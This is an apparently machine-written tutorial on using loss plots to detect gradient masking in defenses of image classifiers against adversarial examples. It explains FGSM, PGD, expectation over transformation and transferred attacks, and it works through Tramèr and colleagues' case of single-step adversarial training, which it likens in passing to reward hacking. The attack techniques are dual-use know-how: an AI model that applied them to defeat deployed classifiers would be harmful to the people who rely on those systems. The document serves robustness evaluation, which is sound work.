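# Plotting a classifier's loss around an input to detect masked gradients

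## Why an attack that follows gradients can fail

A loss plot is a graph of an image classifier's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, as the input image moves along one or two chosen directions while the classifier stays fixed. Researchers draw such plots to check defenses against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier assigns them to the wrong class. The usual way to test a defense is to attack it, and most attacks search for a harmful change by following the gradient of the loss. Such an attack can fail because no harmful change exists, or because the gradients do not lead to the harmful changes that do exist. In the second case, called gradient masking, an attacker with another method can still succeed. A loss plot is one way to look for gradient masking.

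### The loss and its gradient

A classifier receives an image as a list $x$ of $N$ numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 numbers. The network turns them into $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class, known as logits, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and can serve as probabilities:

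$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If $y$ is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

A classifier's loss is 0.01 when it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The classifier must be right if the loss is below 0.69, since the correct class then holds more than half of the probability, and it must be wrong if the loss is above $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes. Between these values, whether it is right depends on how the other classes share the remaining probability.

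The loss depends on the image and the network's weights, written $\theta$. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), compares an attack with training. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images, while an attack changes the image to raise the loss with the weights fixed. Training therefore uses the gradient with respect to the weights, and an attack uses the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, which has one entry for each number in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases.

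### The attacker's problem

The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that an attacker may make to any pixel value. A common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. The permitted inputs form a box around the original image, and the attacker wants the point in the box where the loss is highest:

$$\max_{\delta \in [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^N} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

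For a CIFAR-10 image this box has $2^{3072}$ corners, so nobody can search it exhaustively. The input gradient offers a shortcut. Write $g$ for the gradient at the original image. Close to that image the loss is nearly linear:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \delta_i$$

Each term of the sum involves a single pixel value, so the attacker can maximize the terms one at a time, by adding $\varepsilon$ where $g_i$ is positive and subtracting it where $g_i$ is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

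$$x_{\text{FGSM}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

If the loss is linear throughout the box, FGSM raises it by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, the most that any permitted input can. FGSM also finds the exact worst case for logistic regression, which applies an increasing function to a weighted sum of the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.25.

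Small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in the loss. Suppose that every entry of the gradient has size 0.01 and that the budget is 0.031. Over 3,072 pixel values, the linear formula predicts that the loss will rise by about 0.95. If the attacker instead chose the sign of each change at random, most contributions would cancel, and the loss would typically change by less than 0.02. A search without gradients therefore starts at a large disadvantage, and an attack with a misleading gradient may do little better than random signs.

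Real networks are not linear across the whole box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) allows for this by taking many small steps and computing a new gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel value outside the box back to the nearest edge. PGD-10 is PGD with ten steps. On a linear loss, PGD with enough steps ends at the same corner as FGSM, so the extra steps help only where the gradient changes along the way. Both are first-order attacks, which means they use the loss's gradient but not its curvature.

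In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's result depends on its starting point. For each of several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that no first-order attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss might exist.

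The same authors wrote the training of a robust classifier as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^N} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. Training a classifier to minimize this quantity is called adversarial training. An attack approximates the inner maximum, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the image the attack produced. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM as the attack, which cut one digit classifier's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later used PGD. The choice of attack matters because the weights affect both the classifier's output and the attack, so training can lower the loss on the attack's images either by making the classifier robust or by weakening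 the attack.

### What a failed attack proves

Papers on defenses usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack. This figure is an upper bound on the model's true robustness, because an attack can fail on an image even when a misclassified input exists within the budget, whereas a successful attack proves that one exists by finding it.

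In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call this gap a model's obscurity to an attack, defined as the average worst-case loss in the box minus the average loss that the attack reaches. Nobody can compute obscurity exactly, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. One defense, which used a trained denoiser to clean ImageNet photographs before classification, had 75% accuracy under its original evaluation. Their attack, which estimated slopes from differences in the loss at nearby points, reduced this to zero. The attack only slightly reduced the accuracy of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which started at 47%.

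Papers often overestimated their models' robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a fixed set of four attacks on more than 50 published models. Using a version of the set that required slightly more computation, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in every case but one. For 13 models, the reduction was more than 10%.

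Some of these failures have nothing to do with the model's gradients. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) distinguish failures caused by the loss surface from failures in running the attack. They found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had fooled the model. Other evaluations had stopped after seven or ten steps, before the loss had levelled off. Better code, more steps or a different step size can fix such an attack, but more steps of the same kind may not help when the gradient itself is the problem.

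### Gradient masking and the surfaces it produces

The term gradient masking comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which applied it to defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image. The classifier's output stays constant until another training image becomes the most similar, so an attack has no gradient to follow, even though the inputs it misclassifies still exist. An attacker can instead use a transferred attack, which involves training a substitute model on the defended model's answers, computing an attack on the substitute and applying it to the original. Against one adversarially trained digit classifier, a direct FGSM attack succeeded on 10% of images and a transferred attack of the same size on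 39%. Training with a larger perturbation nearly closed that gap, so the extent to which adversarial training masks gradients can vary.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reserve the phrase "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design necessarily produces masking. Of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They distinguish three types of obfuscated gradients by cause, and the loss around an input would likely look different for each.

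Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, either because some operation in the model has no derivative or because the arithmetic is unstable. One of the defenses, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The code changes only when the pixel value crosses from one level to another, so the loss should look jagged, with abrupt jumps. With adversarial training added, the defense had a reported accuracy of 80%. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the network's output but replaced it with a smooth function when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%.

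Stochastic gradients come from models that make random choices each time they process an image. The gradient for one random choice may be a poor guide to the next, and the loss should look noisy because repeated measurements at the same point give different values. One defense randomly resized and padded every image before classifying it. Averaging the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EoT), reduced this defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

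Vanishing or exploding gradients arise mostly when a defense feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next, many times over, so that the slope shrinks towards zero or grows without limit. PixelDefend, which used a generative model to "purify" an image before classification, was such a case. A vanishing gradient corresponds to a flat surface and an exploding one to a near-vertical wall. Flatness can also come from a very confident classifier, as the formula that Croce and Hein give for the input gradient makes plain:

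$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every coefficient approaches zero, and a computer may round the whole gradient to exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this rounding in classifiers trained to read marks on ballots.

Athalye and colleagues treat separately the case in which a model learns to mask its gradients without anyone designing it to. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found this in networks trained against single-step attacks. The gradient at the original image existed and was neither random nor small, but it pointed towards changes that did little to raise the loss. In this case, the loss surface should bend sharply at the input, so the slope there is a poor guide to the loss even a short distance away.

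The shape of the loss surface does not reliably show what causes the masking. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, describes a function that rounds every pixel to one of 255 levels. On a coarse graph it looks the same as a straight line, although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Masking also has types other than shattered, random and vanishing gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) adds masking from label smoothing, a common training method that sets the target for the correct class slightly below full certainty and is not designed to produce any of those three. Masking can also be partial, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree.

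Athalye and colleagues list five signs that can raise suspicion of masked gradients without a plot of the loss: a single-step attack does better than a many-step one; an attack without access to the model's internals does better than one with it; random sampling finds misclassified inputs that gradient-based attacks miss; a larger perturbation budget doesn't increase the success rate; and an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images. The published evaluation of thermometer encoding showed the second sign, as transferred attacks lowered accuracy to 67% and direct attacks only to 80%. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found a related sign in digit classifiers trained with added noise to protect the privacy of the data. Under some settings, PGD's success rate stopped rising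 after about ten steps and never reached 100%, even with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

Such comparisons can show that an attack is missing something, but they give little indication of why. No single test yet covers every kind of system, according to the literature review *Auto-ART* (2026). A loss plot instead measures the loss at many points around one image. It is meant to show whether the gradient at that image is a fair guide to where the loss is high inside the box and, if not, whether the loss surface is jagged, noisy, flat or sharply curved.

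## How a loss plot around an input is drawn

To draw a two-dimensional loss plot, a researcher picks an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and two directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, each a list of $N$ numbers like the image itself. The plot is a graph of

$$f(a, b) = L(\theta, x + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2, y)$$

where $a$ and $b$ say how far the image has moved along each direction. The points $x + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2$ form a plane through the image, which is a slice of the full input space. A one-dimensional plot uses a single direction, and its slice is a line.

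### The procedure

1. Choose a test image that the classifier gets right. Set the network to classify rather than train, since some layers otherwise let the images in a batch affect one another's outputs.
2. Choose the two directions. A gradient direction takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A direction that leads to a misclassified input requires a successful attack first.
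3. Choose a range for $a$ and $b$, and the number of values within it.
4. For each pair of values, build the image $x + a\,d_1 + b\,d_2$, run the network on it, and record the loss and the predicted class.
5. Draw the losses as a surface, a contour map or a coloured grid, with the range of the vertical axis marked.

Each grid point requires one forward pass. A grid with 41 values on each axis needs 41 × 41 = 1,681 passes, and a line with 41 values needs only 41. No point depends on another, so a graphics processor can compute many at once.

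The range in step 5 matters because plotting software usually stretches the vertical axis to fit the data, so a rise of 0.00005 can look as large as a rise of 5.

### An example with three inputs

A made-up loss with three inputs shows what a plot can add to an attack. The inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0, the attacker may move each of them anywhere between −1 and 1, and the loss is

$$L(a, b, c) = 0.1 + 0.5\,a\,e^{-100a^2} + 2b^2$$

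Suppose that there are two classes, so that the classifier is wrong wherever the loss exceeds 0.69.

The gradient at the starting point is $(0.5, 0, 0)$, so in the linear approximation only $a$ affects the loss, and moving $a$ to 1 would raise it from 0.1 to 0.6. FGSM makes that move, but at $a = 1$ the factor $e^{-100}$ makes the middle term almost zero, and the loss is 0.1 again to more than 40 decimal places. PGD from the same starting point does little better. The slope in $b$ is $4b$, which is zero when $b$ is zero, so PGD never changes $b$. The highest loss it can find by changing $a$ is about 0.121, although setting $b$ to 1 or −1 gives a loss of 2.1.

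A random first step solves the problem. Tramèr and colleagues proposed an attack, R+FGSM, that moves every input by $\alpha$ in a random direction and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(r), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x', y))$$

Here $r$ is random noise from a normal distribution. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the random step leads to one of the eight points $(\pm 0.5, \pm 0.5, \pm 0.5)$. At each point, the loss rises with slope 2 as $b$ moves away from zero, while the slope in $a$ is less than a billionth. The gradient step then takes $b$ to 1 or −1, and the loss reaches 2.1 whatever the random signs were.

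A plot of the $a$–$b$ slice makes the situation plain. The surface is a long valley whose floor runs along the $a$ axis at a height of 0.1. Its walls curve upwards on both sides to 2.1 at $b = 1$ and $b = -1$, and the classifier is wrong on the parts of the walls where $b$ is more than about 0.54 from zero. Near $a = 0$ a small ripple crosses the valley, with a dip to 0.079 at $a = -0.07$ and a crest of 0.121 at $a = 0.07$. The original input lies on the short slope between dip and crest, and its gradient describes that slope and nothing else. (A plot of the $a$–$c$ slice would contain the ripple but not the walls.)

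The ripple is about 2% as high as the walls, so it is easy to overlook in a plot of the whole slice. If the plot covers only values from −0.2 to 0.2, the walls rise by just 0.08 and the ripple stands out. From −0.01 to 0.01, the surface looks like a tilted plane and the gradient appears reliable. Tramèr and colleagues published a wide view and a close view of the same slice because the curvature that gave the attack a misleading gradient was confined to a small area around the image.

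### Grid spacing

A grid can also miss the ripple by stepping over it. These are the heights of the ripple above the valley floor at several values of $a$:

| $a$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 | 0.0195 | 0.0184 | 0.0079 | 0.0018 | 0.00000002 |

The true peak is about 0.021. A grid with points 0.2 apart has no point between 0 and 0.2, so the largest height it records is 0.0018, less than a tenth of the peak. The plot's floor looks almost flat, and a reader would wonder why the gradient at the origin is 0.5. A grid with points 0.05 apart records heights of 0.0195 and 0.0184 and shows the ripple clearly. Over the range from −1 to 1, the coarse grid needs 121 forward passes and the fine one 1,681.

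Plotting software joins neighbouring points with straight lines or flat patches, so a surface always looks smooth between points, whether or not it is. One check is to halve the spacing and see whether the picture changes. This roughly quadruples the computation.

On real models, features of the loss around an input can be only a few pixel levels wide. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) measured an image classifier's accuracy at different FGSM step sizes. Single-step adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 had left the classifier vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Its accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was high at 6/255. For steps against the gradient, accuracy was high at −2/255 and dropped at −6/255. A plot with widely spaced points could miss such drops, and a plot of only positive steps would miss the one at −6/255. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting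 Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) used a 50 × 50 grid from 0 to 8/255 along each direction. The points are about 0.16/255 apart, but the grid covers only one quarter of the slice around the image.

### Choosing the directions

Most of these plots use the gradient, either raw or signed, for one axis. Moving a distance of $\varepsilon$ along the signed gradient gives the FGSM example, so this axis is the natural choice for checking a defense against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. The raw gradient changes some pixels far more than others. It initially increases the loss fastest for a given overall length of the change, so it suits attacks that limit that length.

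A gradient can vary a lot over short distances, and averaging reduces this variation. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a slice whose first axis is the mean gradient over ten noisy copies of the image. The second axis is the part of the plain gradient perpendicular to that mean, so the slice contains both the averaged and the unaveraged direction.

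The second axis is often random. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, paired the signed gradient with a Rademacher vector, whose entries are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the signs of normally distributed noise, which is equivalent. A random axis takes little computation, requires no attack, and can reveal a surface that is rough in every direction, but it is a poor way to find misclassified inputs. When Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, plotted slices of an undefended network, the image was far from any misclassified region in the random direction, while a change of about one pixel level out of 255 along the signed gradients of three different attack losses could be enough to reach one.

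An adversarial direction runs from the image toward an input that fools the model, so the plot shows how the loss changes between them. Tramèr and colleagues took their second axis from the gradient of another network, whose attacks were known to transfer to the model under test. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, pointed one axis at an adversarial example and made the other random. The drawback is that this requires an attack that already works. The model's weakness is known by then, and the plot helps explain why other attacks missed it.

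The axes should be at right angles. Given a gradient direction $d_1$ and some other vector $r$, the researcher can subtract from $r$ the part that lies along $d_1$:

$$d_2 = r - \frac{r \cdot d_1}{d_1 \cdot d_1}\, d_1$$

Without this step, the slice contains the same points, but moving along the second axis also moves the image along the gradient, so a slope that belongs to one direction appears in both. A random vector in thousands of dimensions is already nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the correction matters mainly when both directions come from gradients or attacks.

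### Scale and permitted inputs

Readers need to know the length of the direction to interpret the numbers on an axis. If the direction has entries of 1 and −1, a coordinate of 8/255 means a change of 8/255 in every pixel value. Many programs instead scale the direction so that its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is 1. A coordinate of 8/255 then moves the image a total distance of 0.031, so a typical pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 0.031 divided by $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.0006. To reach a corner of the permitted box along such an axis, the coordinate must be 1.74.

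Scaling the directions to length 1 can make a plot far more local than it looks. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, plotted the loss of a defended ImageNet classifier along two random directions of length 1, from −3/255 to 3/255. The surface was nearly planar, which they took as a sign that the defense did not rely on obfuscated gradients. If the axes are as stated, however, they are very short. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so moving to the end of an axis changes a typical value by about 1/500 of the 4/255 that their attacks allowed. The loss varied by only about 0.00005 across the whole square. Almost any smooth function looks planar at this scale, so the plot gives little information about the loss elsewhere in the region the attacks could reach.

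A plot can also extend outside the box. Suppose that both directions consist of 1s and −1s. Where their signs agree, a pixel value changes by $a + b$ or its negative, and where they differ, by $a - b$ or its negative. The image therefore stays within the budget only if

$$|a| + |b| \leq \varepsilon$$

The points that meet this condition form a diamond that covers half of the square from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. At a corner of the square, about half of the pixel values have changed by $2\varepsilon$ and the rest not at all, so a high loss there does not prove that an attack exists. In the three-input example the whole square is permitted, because each axis changes a different input. Marking the permitted region on the plot helps readers avoid mistaking a high loss outside it for a valid attack.

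Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Tramèr and colleagues clip their attacks to this range, and *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* clips its plotted points in the same way. Clipping ensures that every plotted point is a possible image, but it bends the slice, which would otherwise be a plane. A white pixel cannot become brighter, so in a picture with a large white background many changes have no effect, and the loss may level off for that reason alone. A plot meant to explain an attack should treat out-of-range values as the attack does.

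A related mistake is to perturb the image after normalizing it. Many networks, including the CIFAR-10 models of Teymourian and colleagues, take pixel values that have been normalized by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, which is roughly 0.25 for CIFAR-10. Adding 8/255 to the normalized values therefore changes the pixels by only about 2/255. Perturbing the image before normalizing it avoids this error.

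### Cross-entropy or logit margin

Cross-entropy is the usual choice for the vertical axis because most attacks try to raise it. It has two disadvantages, which Yu and colleagues point out: no single value separates right answers from wrong ones, and large parts of the plot can be blank where the classifier is confident. They plot the logit margin instead:

$$M = z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

The margin is positive where the classifier is right and negative where it is wrong, so the contour at zero is the decision boundary. A higher margin is better for the defender, so an attack moves the input downhill on this surface.

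With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-M})$, where $M$ is the margin. A margin of 20 gives a loss of 0.000000002, and a margin of 10 gives 0.000045. An attack that has cut the margin from 20 to 10 is halfway to the boundary, but the change in loss is too small to see on an axis that runs from 0 to 5. A cross-entropy plot can therefore look flat even when the margin is falling steadily.

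The choice of loss can also change how rough a surface looks. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) contains plots of three adversarially trained models, each drawn once with cross-entropy and once with a loss that combines a margin with the squared distance between the model's probabilities for the original and the altered image. The second loss gave a smoother surface for all three models, and the difference was largest for the model trained with FGSM. The model and the images are the same in both plots, so some of the roughness comes from how cross-entropy converts the model's outputs into a single number. To find out why an attack failed, a researcher should plot the loss that the attack used. A plot with another loss can suggest a better attack.

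### Models that make random choices

One of three ways to plot the loss of a classifier that makes random choices is to make a new random choice at every grid point. The plot then includes the noise that affects an ordinary gradient attack, but the reader cannot tell whether a spike comes from the loss surface or from the random choice.

Another option is to make one random choice and keep it for the entire grid. This removes the noise and shows the surface for that choice, though another choice might give a different shape. A third is to average the loss over many choices at each point, which approximates the surface that an EoT attack tries to climb. Zhang and colleagues drew all three plots for the same defense and found that randomness caused much, but not all, of the surface's roughness.

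Averaging takes a lot of computation and never removes the noise completely. Averaging over n independent draws divides the noise by √n, so 128 draws reduce it by a factor of about 11. Guesmi and Shafique averaged over 128 draws and also used the same sequence of random choices at every grid point, so that differences between neighbouring points come from the change in the image and not from different draws. With 128 draws per point, their 41 × 41 grid requires 215,168 forward passes, compared with 1,681 for a model without randomness.

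### Plots over inputs and plots over weights

The best-known pictures of neural network loss surfaces show something else. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, moved the weights of a trained network $\theta^*$ along two random directions, $\delta$ and $\eta$, and plotted the average loss over a set of $m$ images:

$$f(a, b) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} L(\theta^* + a\,\delta + b\,\eta, x_i, y_i)$$

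Researchers have plotted loss over a network's weights to study why some networks are easier to train than others, and why some make fewer errors on new images. Every grid point in such a plot requires a pass over the whole data set, so a 41 × 41 grid takes about 84 million forward passes for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

Weights also lack a natural scale. In a network with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But a step of fixed size now affects each layer differently, so the same network can look sharp or flat. Li and colleagues showed that this can mislead when comparing networks trained with small and large batches of images. The large-batch network looked sharper at first, but adding weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, made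 the small-batch network look sharper instead. The small-batch network made fewer errors in both cases. Their remedy, filter normalization, rescales each part of a random direction to match the size of the corresponding group of weights. Plots over inputs do not need this correction, because pixel values have a fixed range and the perturbation budget sets the scale.

Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of plot on two networks with the same architecture, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. Both were about 90% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Attacks with a budget of 8/255 reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the adversarially trained network's to 44.71%. When loss was plotted over the weights, both surfaces were wide and flat, with no obvious difference. When it was plotted over the input, the ordinary network's surface was a narrow, steep-sided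 pit around the image, and the adversarially trained network's was much flatter. The steep surface is a sign of vulnerability but not of gradient masking, because an attack can follow a steep slope if the slope continues in the same direction.

Plots of loss over a model's weights are still useful in robustness research. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) plots the loss on adversarial examples as the weights change, and links flatter surfaces to a smaller gap between robustness on training images and on test images. Such a plot is reliable only if the attack that generates the adversarial examples works. If masked gradients cause the attack to fail, the plotted loss will be too low, and the shape of the surface may not reveal the error.

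## Single-step adversarial training on ImageNet: sharp curvature at the data point

Tramèr and colleagues used loss plots to explain why a classifier trained against single-step attacks looked much more robust than it was. The classifier came from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which applied adversarial training to Inception v3, a large network for recognizing photographs, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Previous studies of adversarial training had mostly used small data sets, such as CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

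### The reported robustness

Kurakin and colleagues trained the network on a variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely, $y_{LL}$. Tramèr and colleagues call it Step-LL:

$$x_{\text{LL}} = x - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL}))$$

They avoided plain FGSM because of an effect they named label leaking. A network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images, but 87.0% of images whose pixels FGSM had changed by 16 levels out of 255. They believed that FGSM, which uses the correct label to compute its step, leaves a simple pattern in the image that the network can learn to use to predict the label. The effect disappeared with Step-LL, which does not use the correct label.

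Each training batch had 32 images, and Step-LL altered 16 of them. An altered image counted 0.3 times as much as an unaltered one, so the attack accounted for about 23% of the weight in the loss. The size of the perturbation varied at random from image to image, up to 16 levels. These are the results for a budget of 16 levels:

| Attack | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, Step-LL training |
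|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Step-LL | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| FGSM repeated in 20 small steps | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Step-LL repeated in 20 small steps | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The defense looked almost perfect against single-step attacks but was nearly worthless against 20-step ones. Kurakin and colleagues reported both results, but thought the defense still offered some protection because multi-step attacks transferred poorly between networks. When they computed repeated Step-LL attacks on one undefended network and tried them on another, only 9% to 15% of those that fooled the first network also fooled the second, compared with 47% to 59% for FGSM. An attacker without access to the defended network would therefore have to rely on single-step attacks, which the network seemed able to resist.

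Two results from the same experiments now look like warnings. Accuracy under Step-LL rose slightly as the attack grew larger, from 73.5% at 2 levels to 74.5% at 8. And when Kurakin and colleagues kept the perturbation size fixed during training, the network became robust only to that size, which is why they varied it. A classifier that is right everywhere in a box of 16 levels is also right in the smaller boxes inside it, so robustness to only one size suggests that the attack was missing errors inside the box.

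### Two ways to minimize the training loss

Adversarial training is supposed to minimize the highest loss in the box. Single-step training puts the result of one gradient step in its place, here written for FGSM:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \right]$$

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible network can reach the minimum of this quantity in at least two very different ways. One is to be robust, so that no permitted input has a high loss:

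$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\delta \in [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^N} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \approx 0$$

The other is to have a loss surface that a linear approximation fits badly, so that FGSM ends far below the maximum:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\delta \in [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^N} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

They call this second solution a degenerate minimum. Training measures only the left-hand side, so both solutions score equally well. The three-input example in the previous section has the same defect.

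Once the network has reached this state, further training does little to correct it. The attack produces easy images on which the loss is close to zero, so the weights get almost no updates that would make the network truly robust. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

At the degenerate minimum, training has weakened the attack itself. If the network had only overfitted to one kind of attack, it would resist the perturbations it saw in training, but they would harm other networks as much as before. To check, Tramèr and colleagues computed Step-LL attacks on several networks and applied each to the others, using 10,000 test images and a budget of 16/256. Inception v4 had an error rate of 39.2% on attacks computed on the undefended Inception v3, but only 31.1% on those computed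 on the defended Inception v3.

Weaker attacks are only part of the explanation, because the defended network also learned some resistance to them. Its perturbations gave the undefended Inception v3 an error rate of 36.4%, but gave the defended network only 26.6%. The 2017 version of the study describes a more extreme case, a digit classifier whose signed gradient often traced out the digit, so that the attack merely dimmed it. When the researchers replaced the whole image with the signed gradient, the classifier still classified 43% of the digits correctly.

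Transferred attacks also refuted the argument for indirect protection. With no attack, the defended network's error rate was 22.0%. A Step-LL attack computed with the network's own weights raised this to 26.6%, and the attack transferred from Inception v4 raised it to 36.3%. The transferred attack increased the error rate about three times as much, without using the defended network's weights.

### What the loss plot shows

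To see why the defended network's own gradient was such a poor guide, Tramèr and colleagues plotted its loss at the points

$$x + a\,g + b\,g^{\perp}$$

Here $g$ is the sign of the network's own gradient at the image $x$, and $g^{\perp}$ is a vector of signs at right angles to it. This second direction is the signed gradient of another Inception network (Inception v4 in a further set of ImageNet plots) rather than a random vector. Attacks on that other network transfer to the defended one. The FGSM example and the transferred example therefore each lie at distance $\varepsilon$ along one of the axes, within the budget.

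Close up, the plot shows the loss curving sharply around the image, and the gradient there describes only this small area. The wide view shows a different overall shape, which that gradient does not predict.

The 2017 version describes a similar plot for a digit classifier in more detail. Over the full range, the loss barely changes along the classifier's own signed gradient, while the signed gradient of a second classifier leads to a misclassified input. Very close to the image, however, the loss rises steeply along the classifier's own signed gradient, and faster than along the second classifier's. An attack that measures the slope at the image therefore picks the one direction in the plot along which the loss soon stops rising.

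*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found signs of the same shape without a plot, by measuring how well gradients at unaltered images correlate with gradients at attacked ones. In a network trained by the method of Kurakin and colleagues, one of these correlations became slightly negative for perturbation sizes between 1 and 3. At those distances, a further step along the original gradient lowers the loss. The paper offers this as a possible cause of label leaking, which it also observed when the attack did not use the correct labels. That observation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network simply infers the label from the perturbation, although both mechanisms could contribute.

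Each plot covers one image, and the choice of image affects what the plot shows. For the digit plots, Tramèr and colleagues picked images on which the transferred attack succeeded. The second axis of the ImageNet plots is also an adversarial direction, and for many images the gradient of Inception v4 would not provide one. The plots therefore show what the masking looks like where it occurs, but finding out how common it is requires measurements over many images.

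### Measurements over many images

Tramèr and colleagues first measured how much of the achievable loss a single step obtains, which they call the approximation ratio. The loss reached by a multi-step attack stands in for the unknown maximum:

$$\text{approximation ratio} = \frac{\text{loss after Step-LL}}{\text{loss after a multi-step attack}}$$

Over 1,000 random test images, the average share was 19% for the undefended Inception v3 and 7% for the defended one. The paper says that the attack gets "within" 19% of the optimum, but the figure is the share of the optimum that the attack reaches. The true maximum is at least as high as the loss that the multi-step attack found, so these shares are upper bounds. The averages for a second architecture, Inception ResNet v2, were similar, at 17% without the defense and 8% with it.

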